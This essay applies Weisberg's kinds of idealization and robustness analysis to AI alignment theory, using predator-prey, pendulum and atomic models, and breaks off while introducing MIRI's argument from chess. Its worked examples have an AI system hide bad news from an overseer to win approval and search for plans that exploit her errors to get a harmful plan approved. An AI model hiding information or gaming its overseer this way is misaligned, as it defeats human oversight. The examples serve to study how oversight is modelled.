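# Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization in AI alignment theory

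## What an idealized model is and how its robustness is tested

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their builders and users intend. Alignment theory is the part of the field that uses argument and mathematics. A researcher defines a simple agent, or a simple arrangement of agents and overseers, and derives what would happen. Researchers rely on such models because the systems that worry them most, those much more capable than the people in charge of them, may not exist yet, and researchers can't experiment on a system that hasn't been built. Experiments on existing systems help, but applying their findings to a stronger system requires some theory of what the two have in common.

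The agents in these models are unlike any real machine. Some have unlimited computing power, some never make reasoning mistakes, and some have goals that the theorist drew at random. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations, and have long studied them in physics, economics and biology. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts them by purpose. A theorist may plan to remove the falsehood later, use it to isolate a core cause, or build it into one of several incompatible models. Robustness analysis is the usual method for testing whether a model's conclusion follows from the part that resembles the world or from the part that is false.

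### Models, targets and deliberate falsehoods

A model is a simplified system, usually mathematical, that people study to learn about another system, which philosophers call the target. For example, a pair of equations for two animal populations is a model, and the fish of the Adriatic Sea are one possible target. In alignment, the target is often a system that researchers expect but cannot yet observe.

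A modeler who idealizes knows the assumption is false, unlike someone who makes an ordinary mistake. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, points out that scientists drop a hypothesis when they find out it is false. Everyone knew from the start that no plane is frictionless, so scientists who drop that assumption do so for some other reason. Mäki also separates idealization from abstraction and approximation. In the ordinary sense of those words, abstraction leaves out a feature without asserting anything false about it, as when a physicist calculates the fall of a ball without mentioning its colour. Approximation uses a value close to the exact one and presents it as close, such as 9.8 metres per second squared for gravity.

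Mäki would reserve "idealization" for assumptions with some element of perfection, typically a quantity set to zero or infinity. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, uses the word for any assumption that knowingly misrepresents the target. The wider usage suits alignment better, since the assumption that an AI system's goal is drawn at random is known to be false of real systems but has no element of perfection.

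Three more terms describe the agents that alignment theorists put in their models. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome, and researchers use one either to train an agent or to describe its goals. A warehouse robot, for example, might get 1 for each box delivered and 0 for everything else. An expected-utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Suppose it values each delivered box at 1 and must choose between a safe route that delivers 5 boxes for certain and a risky one with a 60 per cent chance of delivering 10 boxes and a 40 per cent chance of delivering none. The risky route is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent always takes it. No person is that consistent, and no physical computer could weigh every option in a complex environment, so the expected-utility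 maximizer is an idealization.

### Levins and the intersection of lies

A faithful model of an ecosystem would need something like a hundred simultaneous equations with hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. Ecologists in the 1960s therefore used much simpler models, and could not always tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplification. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1966) proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He summarized the approach as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called a result that appears in all the models a robust theorem.

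The core factor is the shared assumption that a modeler credits with producing the result. The derivation's other assumptions are auxiliary. Levins's own example of a robust theorem was his claim that species in an uncertain environment will evolve to tolerate a broad range of conditions. He reached that conclusion from a model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that tracked a single gene with two variants.

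Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned the idea into a four-step procedure. First, the modeler collects a varied group of models and looks for a common result. Second, the modeler looks for the common structure that generates it. These findings combine into a conditional: other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow. Third, the modeler interprets the mathematics as a claim about real things. Fourth, the modeler uses stability analysis to look for the conditions under which the conditional fails.

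### Poisoning predators and prey

Weisberg's example is the predator-prey model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently in the 1920s. Volterra wanted to explain a fact about fisheries, as Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, recounts. During the First World War fishing in the Adriatic fell off, and the share of predatory fish rose. When fishing recovered after the war, the balance shifted back towards the prey. The model has two equations, with V for the number of prey and P for the number of predators:

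dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Without predators, prey multiply at rate r. Predators catch them at a rate that depends on a, convert the catch into new predators with efficiency b, and die at rate m. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the sizes at which the populations balance, P = r/a for predators and V = m/(ab) for prey. The populations cycle around these values without settling on them, but their averages over time equal these values, so these are the right figures to follow.

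With r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the populations balance at 10 prey and 10 predators (in thousands, say). A poison that raises the death rate of both species by 0.2 lowers prey growth to 0.8 and raises predator mortality to 0.7, so the new balance is 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators and 0.7/0.05 = 14 prey. The poison increases the number of prey because that number settles at the level that feeds the predators well enough to replace their dead, and poisoned predators need more food to do that. Fishing acts like the poison, which is why a pause in fishing favoured the predators.

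The model is a crude description of nature, because its prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. Weisberg's next model corrects this by multiplying the prey's growth term by (1 − V/K), where K is the most prey the environment can support. With K = 100, the populations balance at 10 prey and 9 predators, and the poison, entered as a separate death term, moves the balance to 14 and 6.6. (Weisberg represents the poison as a cut in r instead, which gives 6.9 predators.) The endless cycles disappear, since any ceiling makes the populations spiral in towards the balance point, but the poison still leaves more prey and fewer predators. The same happens if each predator's catch also levels off at 10 prey per unit of time, where the poison moves the balance from 10.5 prey and 9.4 predators to 15.1 and 7.0.

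| Model | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after poison |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling on prey | 10 → 14 | 10 → 8 |
| Ceiling of 100 | 10 → 14 | 9 → 6.6 |
| Ceiling of 100, predators with limited appetite | 10.5 → 15.1 | 9.4 → 7.0 |
| Ceiling of 12 | 10 → 9.6 | 1.7 → 0 |

In each of the first three models, more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Weisberg and Reisman (2008) call this relation negative coupling in *The Robust Volterra Principle*. Their version of the conditional, the Volterra principle, is that in a negatively coupled system, other things being equal, a poison that harms both species increases the prey and reduces the predators.

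One can check that the coupling is responsible for the result by removing it. Without predators, the prey stay at their ceiling of 100, and the poison lowers them to 80, as one would expect. Climate scientists run the same kind of check when they leave the rise in carbon dioxide out of a climate model. Lehtinen notes in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that models without this rise typically cannot reproduce the observed warming of about one degree.

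The last row of the table belongs to the fourth step. With a ceiling of 12 prey, the poisoned predators die out, because they would need 14 to hold their numbers. The prey, still poisoned, end up slightly worse off than they began. Their loss depends on an auxiliary assumption, because a poison modelled as a lower birth rate would leave them at the full 12. So "other things being equal" now means, in part, that the environment must be able to feed the predators that survive the poison. Räz proved a general result that includes this condition. In any model where crowding never speeds up prey growth and predators always catch more when prey are more plentiful, the poison lowers the ratio of predators to prey at the balance point. Such a proof, when available, is better than a collection of examples, and Räz argues that it replaces the several models with a single general one.

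### Three ways to vary a model

Weisberg and Reisman distinguish three kinds of robustness by what the modeler changes. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the parameter values change. The Volterra principle, for example, holds in the original model for any positive values of a, b and m, and any r large enough for the prey to outgrow the poison. Structural robustness is tested by changing the model's mechanisms, such as the ceiling or the limited appetite, and representational robustness by changing its mathematical form. Weisberg and Reisman tested the latter by replacing the equations for whole populations with a simulation of individual animals, which live and die by chance in discrete steps of space and time, and found that the principle still held.

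A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. The predator-prey cycles, for example, appear for every positive choice of r, a, b and m, so a modeler who varied only these numbers would conclude that the cycles were very robust. But even the smallest amount of crowding among the prey destroys them. Similarly, a theorem about perfectly rational agents may hold for all probabilities but fail once the agents make mistakes. Varying the numbers is usually the easiest test, but it doesn't show whether the idealization itself is harmless.

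### The objection that false models prove nothing

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued against robustness analysis in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). They distinguish three cases. If the modeler knows that at least one model in the group is true, then a result that follows from all of them must be true. If every model is false, or if nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement shows nothing about the truth of the result. Räz summarizes the objection as "independent lies are still lies." Weisberg adds that people turn to robustness analysis precisely when all their models are idealized, which is a case where, on this argument, it fails.

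Harris's comparison with measurement explains why the objection is stronger than it may look. Someone who steps on several scales from different manufacturers and reads 300 pounds on each has good reason to believe the figure. Her weight causes the readings, so her weighing 300 pounds would explain why they agree. Facts about the world don't cause the output of a set of equations in this way. Several models with false assumptions may agree on a conclusion that happens to be true, but its truth would not explain their agreement.

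Levins's 1966 paper gives an example of misleading agreement between models. Two quite different models, one of a single population with a ceiling and one of many interacting species without a ceiling, both implied that species with a higher rate of increase have smaller average populations. Levins traced this agreement to a shared quirk: in both models, a higher rate of increase also unintentionally made an overgrown population crash faster. Adding a constant death rate from outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result. With a ceiling of 100 and an outside death rate of 0.2, a species that grows at 0.5 settles at 60, and one that grows at 1 settles at 80.

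Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that his critics misunderstood the logic of the method because they treated each model as a whole, either true or false. A model combines a core C, which may well be true, with auxiliary assumptions A1, A2 and so on, which are there for convenience. If C implies the result when combined with any one of the listed auxiliaries, then C implies the result whenever at least one of them holds. If the list covers every admissible alternative, C implies the result by itself. The list is hardly ever complete, and Levins claimed only that confidence should grow as it includes more of the plausible alternatives. Observation has a separate role, in choosing the core and testing the predictions.

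Weisberg accepts much of the objection. On his account, robustness analysis identifies a conditional but does not confirm anything. The conditional is supported by the past success of the mathematics used to state it, which he calls low-level confirmation. Ecologists trust what follows from coupled differential equations because such equations have represented real populations well. To use the conditional to predict what will happen in a particular lake, a scientist still has to show that the common structure is present there and that no other cause overrides it.

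If several models of expected-utility maximizers in alignment theory, each with different auxiliary assumptions, all implied some dangerous behaviour, their agreement would identify the shared core factor that the behaviour depends on. It would not show whether a trained neural network has that factor, whether something else in the network or its surroundings would block the effect, or whether the mathematics of utility maximization represents such networks well. Population equations gained credibility by predicting populations, and models of utility maximizers likewise need evidence about AI systems, which further agreement among the models cannot supply.

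Philosophers have not settled their side of the dispute. Lehtinen reports that Brian McLoone joined Orzack and Sober in 2025 to renew their criticism. They argue that if a set of assumptions implies a result, that is a truth of logic, from which a perfectly rational reasoner learns nothing. Such a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, which makes it an idealization much like the agents of alignment theory. Lehtinen answers that real modelers do not know in advance what their assumptions imply. When someone derives the poison result without a certain assumption, the others learn that the assumption was dispensable, and they may reasonably become more confident that the coupling is what matters. Lehtinen concedes to Orzack and Sober that this gain is non-empirical. Evidence about the world supports the result only indirectly, by supporting the model's components or other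 results that rest on them, and Lehtinen allows that this support may never be very strong.

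## Three purposes an idealization can serve

Modelers can use robustness analysis to find out which assumptions a result depends on. To judge whether this undermines the result, one has to know why they made each assumption. In the predator-prey model, ecologists left out a ceiling on the prey population only to keep the equations simple, so they would have had reason to distrust the poison result if it had vanished when they added one. The result does vanish when they remove the predators, but this supports their explanation, because they claim that the predators are responsible for it.

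Weisberg classifies idealizations by the reasons for making them. For each kind, *Three Kinds of Idealization* describes what the modeler does, what justifies it, and what a perfect model would look like, which Weisberg calls the representational ideal. Modelers can aim at an ideal without expecting to reach it. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg's literature review, *Idealization* (2014), keeps the same three kinds, each with its own justification.

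### Weisberg's three kinds

A Galilean idealizer distorts a theory because the undistorted version is too hard to compute. The philosopher Ernan McMullin named the practice in 1985 after Galileo, who wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice 2013) recounts that Galileo had no vacuum, so he studied the cases with the least resistance and assumed that bodies in a vacuum would behave in nearly the same way. The justification is practical, and it lapses once computers or mathematics improve enough to handle the full problem. The representational ideal is completeness, a model accurate about every property of the target, so progress should remove Galilean idealizations one after another.

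A minimalist idealizer keeps only the core causal factors, the ones that make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs and to its essential character. A standard example is Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas. One can derive it by assuming that gas molecules never collide with one another. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions make no difference to the law. According to the philosopher Michael Strevens, the modeler signals that the collisions are irrelevant by setting them to zero. Because they are irrelevant, having better computers is no reason to add them to the model. Minimalist idealization is justified because it helps explain the phenomenon, and its ideal is a model that includes only the core factors and represents them accurately.

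Putting details back can even make a model worse at explaining. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling modelled a city as a grid of households, each of which moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own type. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran 2026) describes a simulation in which households are content if 30 per cent of their neighbours resemble them, yet they end up with almost 70 per cent. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg imagine adding realistic psychology, a real city map and the real obstacles to moving house. The city might well segregate as before, but nobody could tell which part of the model was responsible.

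Multiple-models idealization is the practice of building several related models that contradict one another about the causes of a phenomenon, without expecting a single best one to emerge. It is justified because modelers have goals that trade off against one another. Measuring every parameter of one lake gives a fisheries manager a more precise forecast but makes the model less general, and so less useful to a theorist who wants a principle that holds for all lakes. Weisberg's example is the US National Weather Service, which forecasts with three incompatible models because it has found that this gives the most accurate predictions. No single representational ideal applies to all the models, and progress need not remove any particular falsehood, because a better version of one model may still be bad at what another does well.

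Rohwer and Rice argue that biologists also use a fourth kind of idealization, for models that have no particular target. Philosophers also disagree about how literally to take the removal of Galilean idealizations. For example, Luo and Chua (*De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, 2026) think the usual standard is too strict.

### One model, different purposes

A model's equations don't determine which kind of idealization it is. Weisberg shows this with the oscillator model of a chemical bond, which treats two atoms as balls joined by a spring. In the simplest version, the harmonic oscillator, the spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has stretched, and the bond vibrates at a frequency that depends only on the spring's stiffness and the atoms' masses. The model leaves out electrons, although they hold the atoms together.

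One chemist may use the spring model because a full quantum calculation would take too long. She is a Galilean idealizer and will drop the model when she gets a faster computer. Another may use it because only stiffness and mass matter to the phenomenon he wants to explain. He is a minimalist and would keep it even if the full calculation took no time.

The two chemists would also react differently to the same measurements. Hydrogen chloride gas absorbs infrared light most strongly at about 2,886 waves per centimetre, a unit proportional to frequency. If a chemist replaces the hydrogen with deuterium, which is twice as heavy, the spring model predicts that the frequency will fall by a factor of 1.39, to about 2,070. The measured value is 2,091. That error of one per cent hardly matters to a minimalist who wants to explain why heavier atoms vibrate more slowly. The model also predicts that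 any further absorption will lie at exact multiples of 2,886, so the next should come at 5,772. It comes at 5,668, because a real bond weakens as it stretches and eventually breaks. The Galilean chemist will see that gap as work still to do and add a correction to the spring. The minimalist can ignore it unless he becomes interested in how bonds break, in which case the model lacks a core factor, because a harmonic spring never breaks.

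Mäki concludes from such cases that idealizations differ in function rather than in kind. His main example is a model of land use that the German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen published in 1826. It has one town on a flat, evenly fertile plain, and farmers who are perfectly informed and rational. Land costs more near the town and transport costs more from far away, so farmers who balance the two costs grow their crops in rings around the town. An economist can use this model to isolate the effect of distance. Another can treat it as the first in a series and add rivers, hills and other towns to explain a real region.

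A third use is as a benchmark. The economist compares a real region with the rings and asks what caused each departure from them, so the explanation comes from whatever the model leaves out. Mäki finds the same use of perfect rationality in the sociologist Max Weber, who proposed to identify the effects of error and emotion by comparing real conduct with what a fully rational person would have done. Weisberg does not list benchmarks as a separate kind of idealization, but they matter in alignment theory because a theorist may describe a perfect reasoner only to measure how far real ones fall short.

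### From a false assumption to a claim that can be true

Economists often assume that a country has no foreign trade. The assumption is literally false of every country, but Mäki argues that it shouldn't be read literally. The economist may mean that the country's trade is negligible for the purpose at hand, or that the model applies only to countries with almost no trade. She may mean only that the assumption makes the mathematics easier, or that she will relax it in a later version of the model. Each of these claims could be true, and each needs different evidence.

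The same four readings apply to the assumption that the human overseer of an AI system is perfectly rational. An overseer judges what the system does or proposes and can reject it. A perfectly rational one would know what she wants, draw the right conclusion from all her evidence and always choose the best option, which no real person does.

On the negligibility reading, the overseer makes mistakes, but they are too few or too small to matter. Whether they matter depends on what the model is used for. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 plans, of which 90 are worth 1 each to the overseer and 10 are worth −20 each. If she never errs, she approves the 90 good plans and gains 90. If she has a 1% chance of misjudging each plan, her expected gain is about 87, so assuming perfect rationality does little harm. But if each bad plan is worth −2,000, the same error rate gives her an expected loss of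 about 111, and she would do better to reject everything.

Ravichandran tells a story from an engineering class that makes the same point. Two students built an elevator out of Lego and found a simple model that described its motion well apart from some noise. The controller they designed with this model failed badly, but one designed with a more complex model worked. The simple model had left out details that were essential for controlling the elevator, though negligible for describing its motion.

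On the applicability reading, the model applies only to overseers who are close to perfect. Galileo's law of falling bodies, which ignores the air, works for a cannonball but fails for a feather, a comparison that the economist Milton Friedman made famous and Mäki takes up. An overseer who uses software to check a mathematical proof is like the cannonball, because the software settles whether the proof is valid, while one who reads an AI system's advice on a company's ten-year strategy is like the feather. A theorist who means the assumption this way is making a modest claim that is probably true, but the result may not cover systems much more capable than their overseers, which are the ones alignment theorists worry about most.

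Idealizing the overseer nearly always makes the theory more tractable. To describe a perfectly rational overseer, a theorist needs only the overseer's goals, evidence and a rule for choosing the best option. Describing a real one also requires knowing which mistakes the overseer makes and how they depend on tiredness, deadlines and the wording of the AI system's reports. But making the theorist's work easier is no reason to expect the result to hold for real overseers.

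If we read the assumption as an early step, the theorist is promising a later version of the model in which the overseer makes mistakes, and readers can check in a few years whether that version exists.

These readings correspond roughly to Weisberg's purposes. A Galilean idealizer claims that the assumption makes the problem tractable and promises to relax it later. A minimalist claims that the effect of what the assumption leaves out is negligible. Either may also limit where the model applies. A theorist who works with multiple models needs a claim missing from Mäki's list, namely that another model in the set does not make the assumption.

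### What each purpose requires

Each justification implies a test, and a modeler who relies on the justification owes readers that test.

A Galilean idealizer claims that the falsehood is temporary and that the result is approximately right in the meantime. The first claim commits her to a removal path, a way of replacing the falsehood with something truer. On McMullin's account, theory has to guide the replacement, so a patch chosen only because it rescues the result does not count. The second claim commits her to a result that survives the replacement, perhaps with different numbers.

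Suppose a theorist has shown that a perfect overseer does better by reviewing the 100 plans than by rejecting them all. The first step in removing this idealization is to let the overseer misjudge each plan with probability e. If each bad plan she approves causes a loss of L, her expected gain is 90(1 − e) − 10eL, which is positive only when e is less than 9/(9 + L). If L is 20, the result holds for error rates up to 31 per cent, but if L is 2,000, it fails above 0.45 per cent. Someone could check this condition against the performance of real reviewers.

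The next step is harder, because an AI system might look for the overseer's mistakes. Suppose a system wants to get a harmful plan approved and can predict her verdicts. If she wrongly approves 1 per cent of harmful plans, independently of one another, a system that searches through 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one she would approve, and one that searches through 300 has a 95 per cent chance. A result can therefore hold when random errors are introduced but fail when a system can exploit them, so a removal path that stops after random errors leaves out a step that matters to alignment.

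A factor makes a difference to a result if the result would have been different without it. The minimalist therefore has to test two claims: that the result would disappear without the core factor, and that it would remain without any given auxiliary assumption. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a view that covers the second claim: an idealized factor is irrelevant if correcting it would barely change the model's predictions. So the minimalist, like the Galilean, has to try out a more realistic assumption, but he does it once, as a check, and can then go back to the simple model.

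A theorist might argue that an AI system will hide bad news from its overseer because it is rewarded for her approval. The reward for approval is the core factor. If the system gets the same reward whatever the overseer thinks, it has no reason to hide anything, so the model passes the test of removing the core factor. But the result also depends on how rational the overseer is, which the theorist might regard as an auxiliary assumption that should make no difference. Suppose the system has a report whose quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and can either show it to her or keep silent, but cannot falsify it. An overseer who takes silence at face value will guess the average, 3, so a system with a report of quality 1 or 2 does better to hide it. A perfectly rational overseer who knows the system has a report will infer from silence that the report is poor. If systems with a 1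 or a 2 keep silent, she will guess 1.5, so the system with a 2 does better to show its report, and then silence can only mean a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

So a rational overseer learns all the news, including the bad news that stays hidden from a naive one. Because the overseer's rationality makes a difference to the result, this theorist cannot defend it as a minimalist idealization. He would have to treat rationality as one of the core factors or put a more realistic overseer in the model.

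A theorist who uses multiple models should choose models that make different false assumptions. Suppose that three weather models each miss tomorrow's temperature by about 3 degrees. If their errors are independent, the average of the three forecasts will typically miss by about 1.7 degrees. If their errors are identical, the average will miss by 3 degrees, and the second and third models add nothing. The theorist should also state what each model gives up and what it gains. Otherwise readers can't tell a deliberate set of models from a failure to decide between them, and they won't know which model to trust when two disagree. Forecasters can compare their predictions with the next day's weather. A theorist who models AI systems that nobody has built yet can't make this check, so the argument for using several models has to rest more heavily on their independence and on the stated trade-offs.

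| | Galilean | Minimalist | Multiple-models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the modeler does | Distorts a theory so that it becomes tractable | Keeps only the core factors | Builds several incompatible models |
| Justification | Present limits of computing and mathematics | Explanation | Goals that trade off against one another |
| Representational ideal | Accuracy about everything | Accuracy about the core factors only | No single ideal |
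| Should progress remove the falsehood? | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| What the modeler owes | A removal path, and a result that survives it | A result that survives changes to the auxiliary assumptions and fails without the core factor | Independent models, and a stated trade-off between them |
| What "the overseer is perfectly rational" means | Her mistakes will come in later | Her mistakes make no difference here | Another model in the set has an overseer who makes mistakes |

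The columns differ most in the row about progress. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) likewise observe in *Deidealization* that philosophers have distinguished kinds of idealization largely by whether de-idealization is desirable.

### How to find a purpose that a paper does not state

Few theorists say which purpose their assumptions serve. "We assume that the human is rational" reads the same whichever purpose the theorist has in mind, so readers have to look for evidence elsewhere in the paper. Mäki warns that readers who guess wrong will judge the assumption by a standard it was never meant to meet.

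The limitations section is the obvious first place to look for the purpose of an idealization. A Galilean idealizer will list the rational overseer there as a shortcoming. A minimalist will leave her out of the section or explain why a more realistic overseer would change nothing important. Someone who works with multiple models will name another model that covers the gap. This evidence is fairly weak, because reviewers expect authors to admit unrealistic assumptions, and many do so out of habit.

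The theorist's planned next step is more informative about the purpose of an idealization. A theorist who plans to replace the model's perfect overseer with a fallible one is treating the perfection as a Galilean idealization. One who plans to look for the core factor in existing AI systems, and doesn't plan to change the overseer, is probably a minimalist. Plans are easy to announce, however, so it helps to check whether the theorist's later papers carried them out.

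Authors often make an idealization's purpose clearest when they answer critics. Suppose a critic objects that real overseers make mistakes. "We will add them" is a Galilean answer, "they would not affect the conclusion" is a minimalist one, and "that is true, and we use a different model for that question" is a multiple-models one. An author may also reply that the result was only ever about overseers who rarely err, which limits where the model applies. If the same author gives one critic the Galilean answer and another the minimalist one, the purpose is unsettled, and the model must pass the tests for both.

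When these signs conflict, one can ask what the author would do if offered an equally tractable model with a realistic overseer. A Galilean idealizer would switch to it, a minimalist would decline it, and a user of multiple models would add it to the collection. It is best to ask this about one assumption at a time, since a paper can make a Galilean assumption about the overseer and a minimalist one about the AI system.

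Ravichandran, for example, states the purpose of idealization in a doctoral thesis in computer science. The thesis is about how people choose between ambitious and modest goals, not about AI alignment. In a chapter on what theoretical models are for, Ravichandran distinguishes the three kinds of idealization, following Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, and says that models of this sort mostly use the minimalist and multiple-models kinds. The chapter also advises modelers to write down what a model should show before they build it, because otherwise it is too easy to change the standard for success afterward.

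Ravichandran's models assume that people are rational, and Ravichandran acknowledges that this was partly for mathematical convenience, which is a Galilean reason. The thesis also gives a better reason. In one of the models, members of a poor community choose in turn between an ambitious path and a safe one, and each can see what the others before them chose. A few discouraging choices early on can lead everyone afterwards to play safe, even though all of them reason perfectly. Assuming rationality therefore helps show that being rational is not enough to protect people from this trap. An alignment theorist could similarly argue that some AI system would deceive even a perfectly rational overseer. But a theorist could not use the same assumption to show that oversight works, because a perfect overseer makes oversight look easier than it is.

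As a remedy, Ravichandran uses the model to design a subsidy for those who choose the ambitious path. If the subsidy is too small, it changes nobody's mind. If it is too large, later members conclude that the earlier ones did it for the money, and they go back to playing safe when the payments stop. A subsidy of the right size sways only people who were already leaning towards ambition, so their choices still carry information. The calculation relies heavily on the convenient assumption that every member correctly works out why the others chose as they did, and Ravichandran concedes that this makes it harder to judge how relevant such interventions are to the real world. A Galilean test would add people who sometimes misread their neighbours' motives, and check whether the same subsidy still frees the community from the trap.

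## Galilean idealization and the study of agents with unlimited computing power

A Galilean idealizer has to offer a way to remove the false assumption and a result that still holds without it. Physicists have sometimes managed both, and their successes give a standard for judging alignment research on agents with unlimited computing power. This research looks Galilean at first sight because real computers have limits, which anyone who ignores them will presumably have to put back one day.

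### Putting the complications back

*Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi, 2022) summarizes the distinctions McMullin drew within Galilean idealization. In causal idealization, scientists simplify the situation itself, as Galileo did by studying bodies that met little resistance. In construct idealization, they simplify the model instead. They may distort something they know about, which McMullin called formal idealization, or leave something unspecified because nobody knows it yet, which he called material idealization. An example of material idealization is Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, which included a nucleus without specifying what it was made of.

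Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is an example of successful formal idealization. Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and motionless, which implied that light from ionized helium should have exactly four times the frequency of the corresponding light from hydrogen. The astronomer Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr then gave each nucleus its real mass, let it move, and got 4.0016. The correction came from ordinary mechanics, which already determines how a light body and a heavy one circle each other, so Bohr did not choose it to rescue the result. Three years later Arnold Sommerfeld added the effects of relativity, and Luo and Chua recount that this also predicted a fine splitting in hydrogen's spectral lines.

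McMullin took the success of such corrections as evidence that Bohr's original model had captured something of the atom's real structure. Bakshi calls one version of this argument a "cheap way out". There is also some reason for caution in the history of Bohr's model, since physicists abandoned its orbits in the 1920s even though the corrections had worked.

The pendulum is a cleaner case. Gravity pulls a swinging weight back towards the lowest point with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle of the string from the vertical. Because the exact equation is awkward to solve, textbooks replace sin θ with θ itself:

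d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ becomes d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) θ

Here L is the length of the string and g the acceleration due to gravity. The simplified equation gives a period of T₀ = 2π√(L/g), the same for large swings as for small ones. The true period depends on the largest angle θ₀, measured in radians:

T = T₀ (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

For a pendulum one metre long, T₀ is 2.006 seconds.

| Largest angle | How far θ exceeds sin θ | True period | How far it exceeds T₀ | Excess predicted by the first correction alone |
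|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.5% | 2.010 s | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 30° | 4.7% | 2.041 s | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 90° | 57% | 2.368 s | 18% | 15% |

The error is a known function of the distortion and approaches zero as the swing gets smaller, so anyone using the simple formula can work out in advance when it is accurate enough. A clockmaker who can tolerate an error of one second a day must keep the swing below about 0.8 degrees on either side of vertical.

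In *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, Wayne concludes that Galileo's pendulum was not a Galilean idealization. Galileo assumed that air resistance is proportional to speed, and the equation corrected for such resistance has an exact solution. For real pendulums like Galileo's, though, part of the resistance grows with the square of the speed. Physicists can still calculate the motion as accurately as they like, but they have to assume beforehand that the swings will change slowly, which Wayne says they know from watching pendulums and not from the equation.

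That seems too strong, since the calculation works and the correction to the period is tiny, but Wayne has found a real difficulty. A pendulum without friction swings forever, and one with any friction eventually stops. Halving the friction keeps the frictionless model accurate for about twice as long, but the model is still wrong about what happens in the end. A model that sets some quantity to zero or infinity can be a good guide over any practical length of time and still be wrong about the long run, or it can be right about the long run and a poor guide over practical lengths of time. Both possibilities matter for theories of unlimited computers.

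### Why removal is rarely a reversal

Knuuttila and Morgan object to the idea that a modeler can undo an idealization by reversing the steps that produced it. Modelers seldom begin with a full description of the world and remove details, so they have no full description to return to. For example, nobody has ever had a complete account of a self-improving AI system from which to remove the limits on its computing power.

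According to Knuuttila and Morgan, modelers instead do several kinds of constructive work. They may have to recompose the model, because the factors they left out interact with those they kept, and many small omissions can add up to a large one. They may have to reformulate it, because the mathematics of the simple version stops working when they change one assumption. They may need to give an abstract concept such as utility concrete content. And they may have to fit the model to each place where they use it, because an anti-poverty scheme based on one model of behaviour can succeed in one region and fail in another.

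Their example of the economist Frank Knight comes close to alignment theory. In 1921 Knight described a perfectly rational economic man with complete knowledge of the present and complete foresight. He later remarked that this man was really a slot machine, without intelligence or reasoning power. Someone who already knows everything never has to work anything out. To make the man more realistic by taking away some of his knowledge, an economist has to add a way of reasoning under ignorance, and the original model contains no hint of how that works. Similarly, a theorist who removes an agent's unlimited computing power has to say how the agent decides what to think about and what to believe about questions it hasn't finished working on.

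Luo and Chua agree that scientists never have the full representation of anything, and that a standard requiring one is a philosopher's invention. They think a modeler can justify an idealized model by showing that it is close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic, which may itself contain idealizations. They describe several ways to do this.

The pendulum illustrates the strictest way to justify an idealization, in which the modeler varies a quantity within one family of models and shows that the results converge. Where nobody can do that, a different family of models may contain the same feature. The first exact descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities, where the theory breaks down. They could not test this by gradually relaxing the symmetry, because the equations were too hard to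 solve. In 1965 Roger Penrose used different mathematics, with no symmetry assumption, to prove that singularities form under quite general conditions. The two approaches define a singularity differently, one by infinite curvature and the other by paths that end abruptly, but Luo and Chua argue that the concept is continuous between them. A modeler can also compare the idealized model directly with measurements. Physicists trusted Bohr's model partly because it predicted a constant that they had already measured.

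This is a reasonable account of physics, and it gives alignment theorists more options than full removal of the idealization would. It still requires something more realistic to compare the model with. Astronomers could compare their models with a theory of gravity, and chemists can compare theirs with real gases. Theorists of self-improving agents can't measure an agent that nobody has built, so they have to compare their models with more realistic models.

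### Solving the problem for an unlimited computer first

The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on the risks of superhuman AI since the early 2000s. Its researchers defended a method they called unbounded analysis. The method is to first find an "unbounded solution", a program that would solve the problem on a computer of unlimited size and speed, and only then look for a "bounded solution" that a real computer could run.

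Their favourite illustration was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, and argued correctly that a person was hiding inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. Gears can carry out a calculation, he reasoned, because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no particular move follows necessarily from a position on a chessboard. A bigger machine would not have helped Poe, because he was missing the idea of a search tree, which branches into all the legal moves, then all the replies, and so on to the end of the game. A program can work back from the final positions to find the best move at the start.

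Claude Shannon described this solution in 1950. He estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, too many for any real computer to examine, and suggested looking only a few moves ahead and roughly scoring the resulting positions. It took several new ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The argument from chess to alignment has four steps, and they aren't equally strong.

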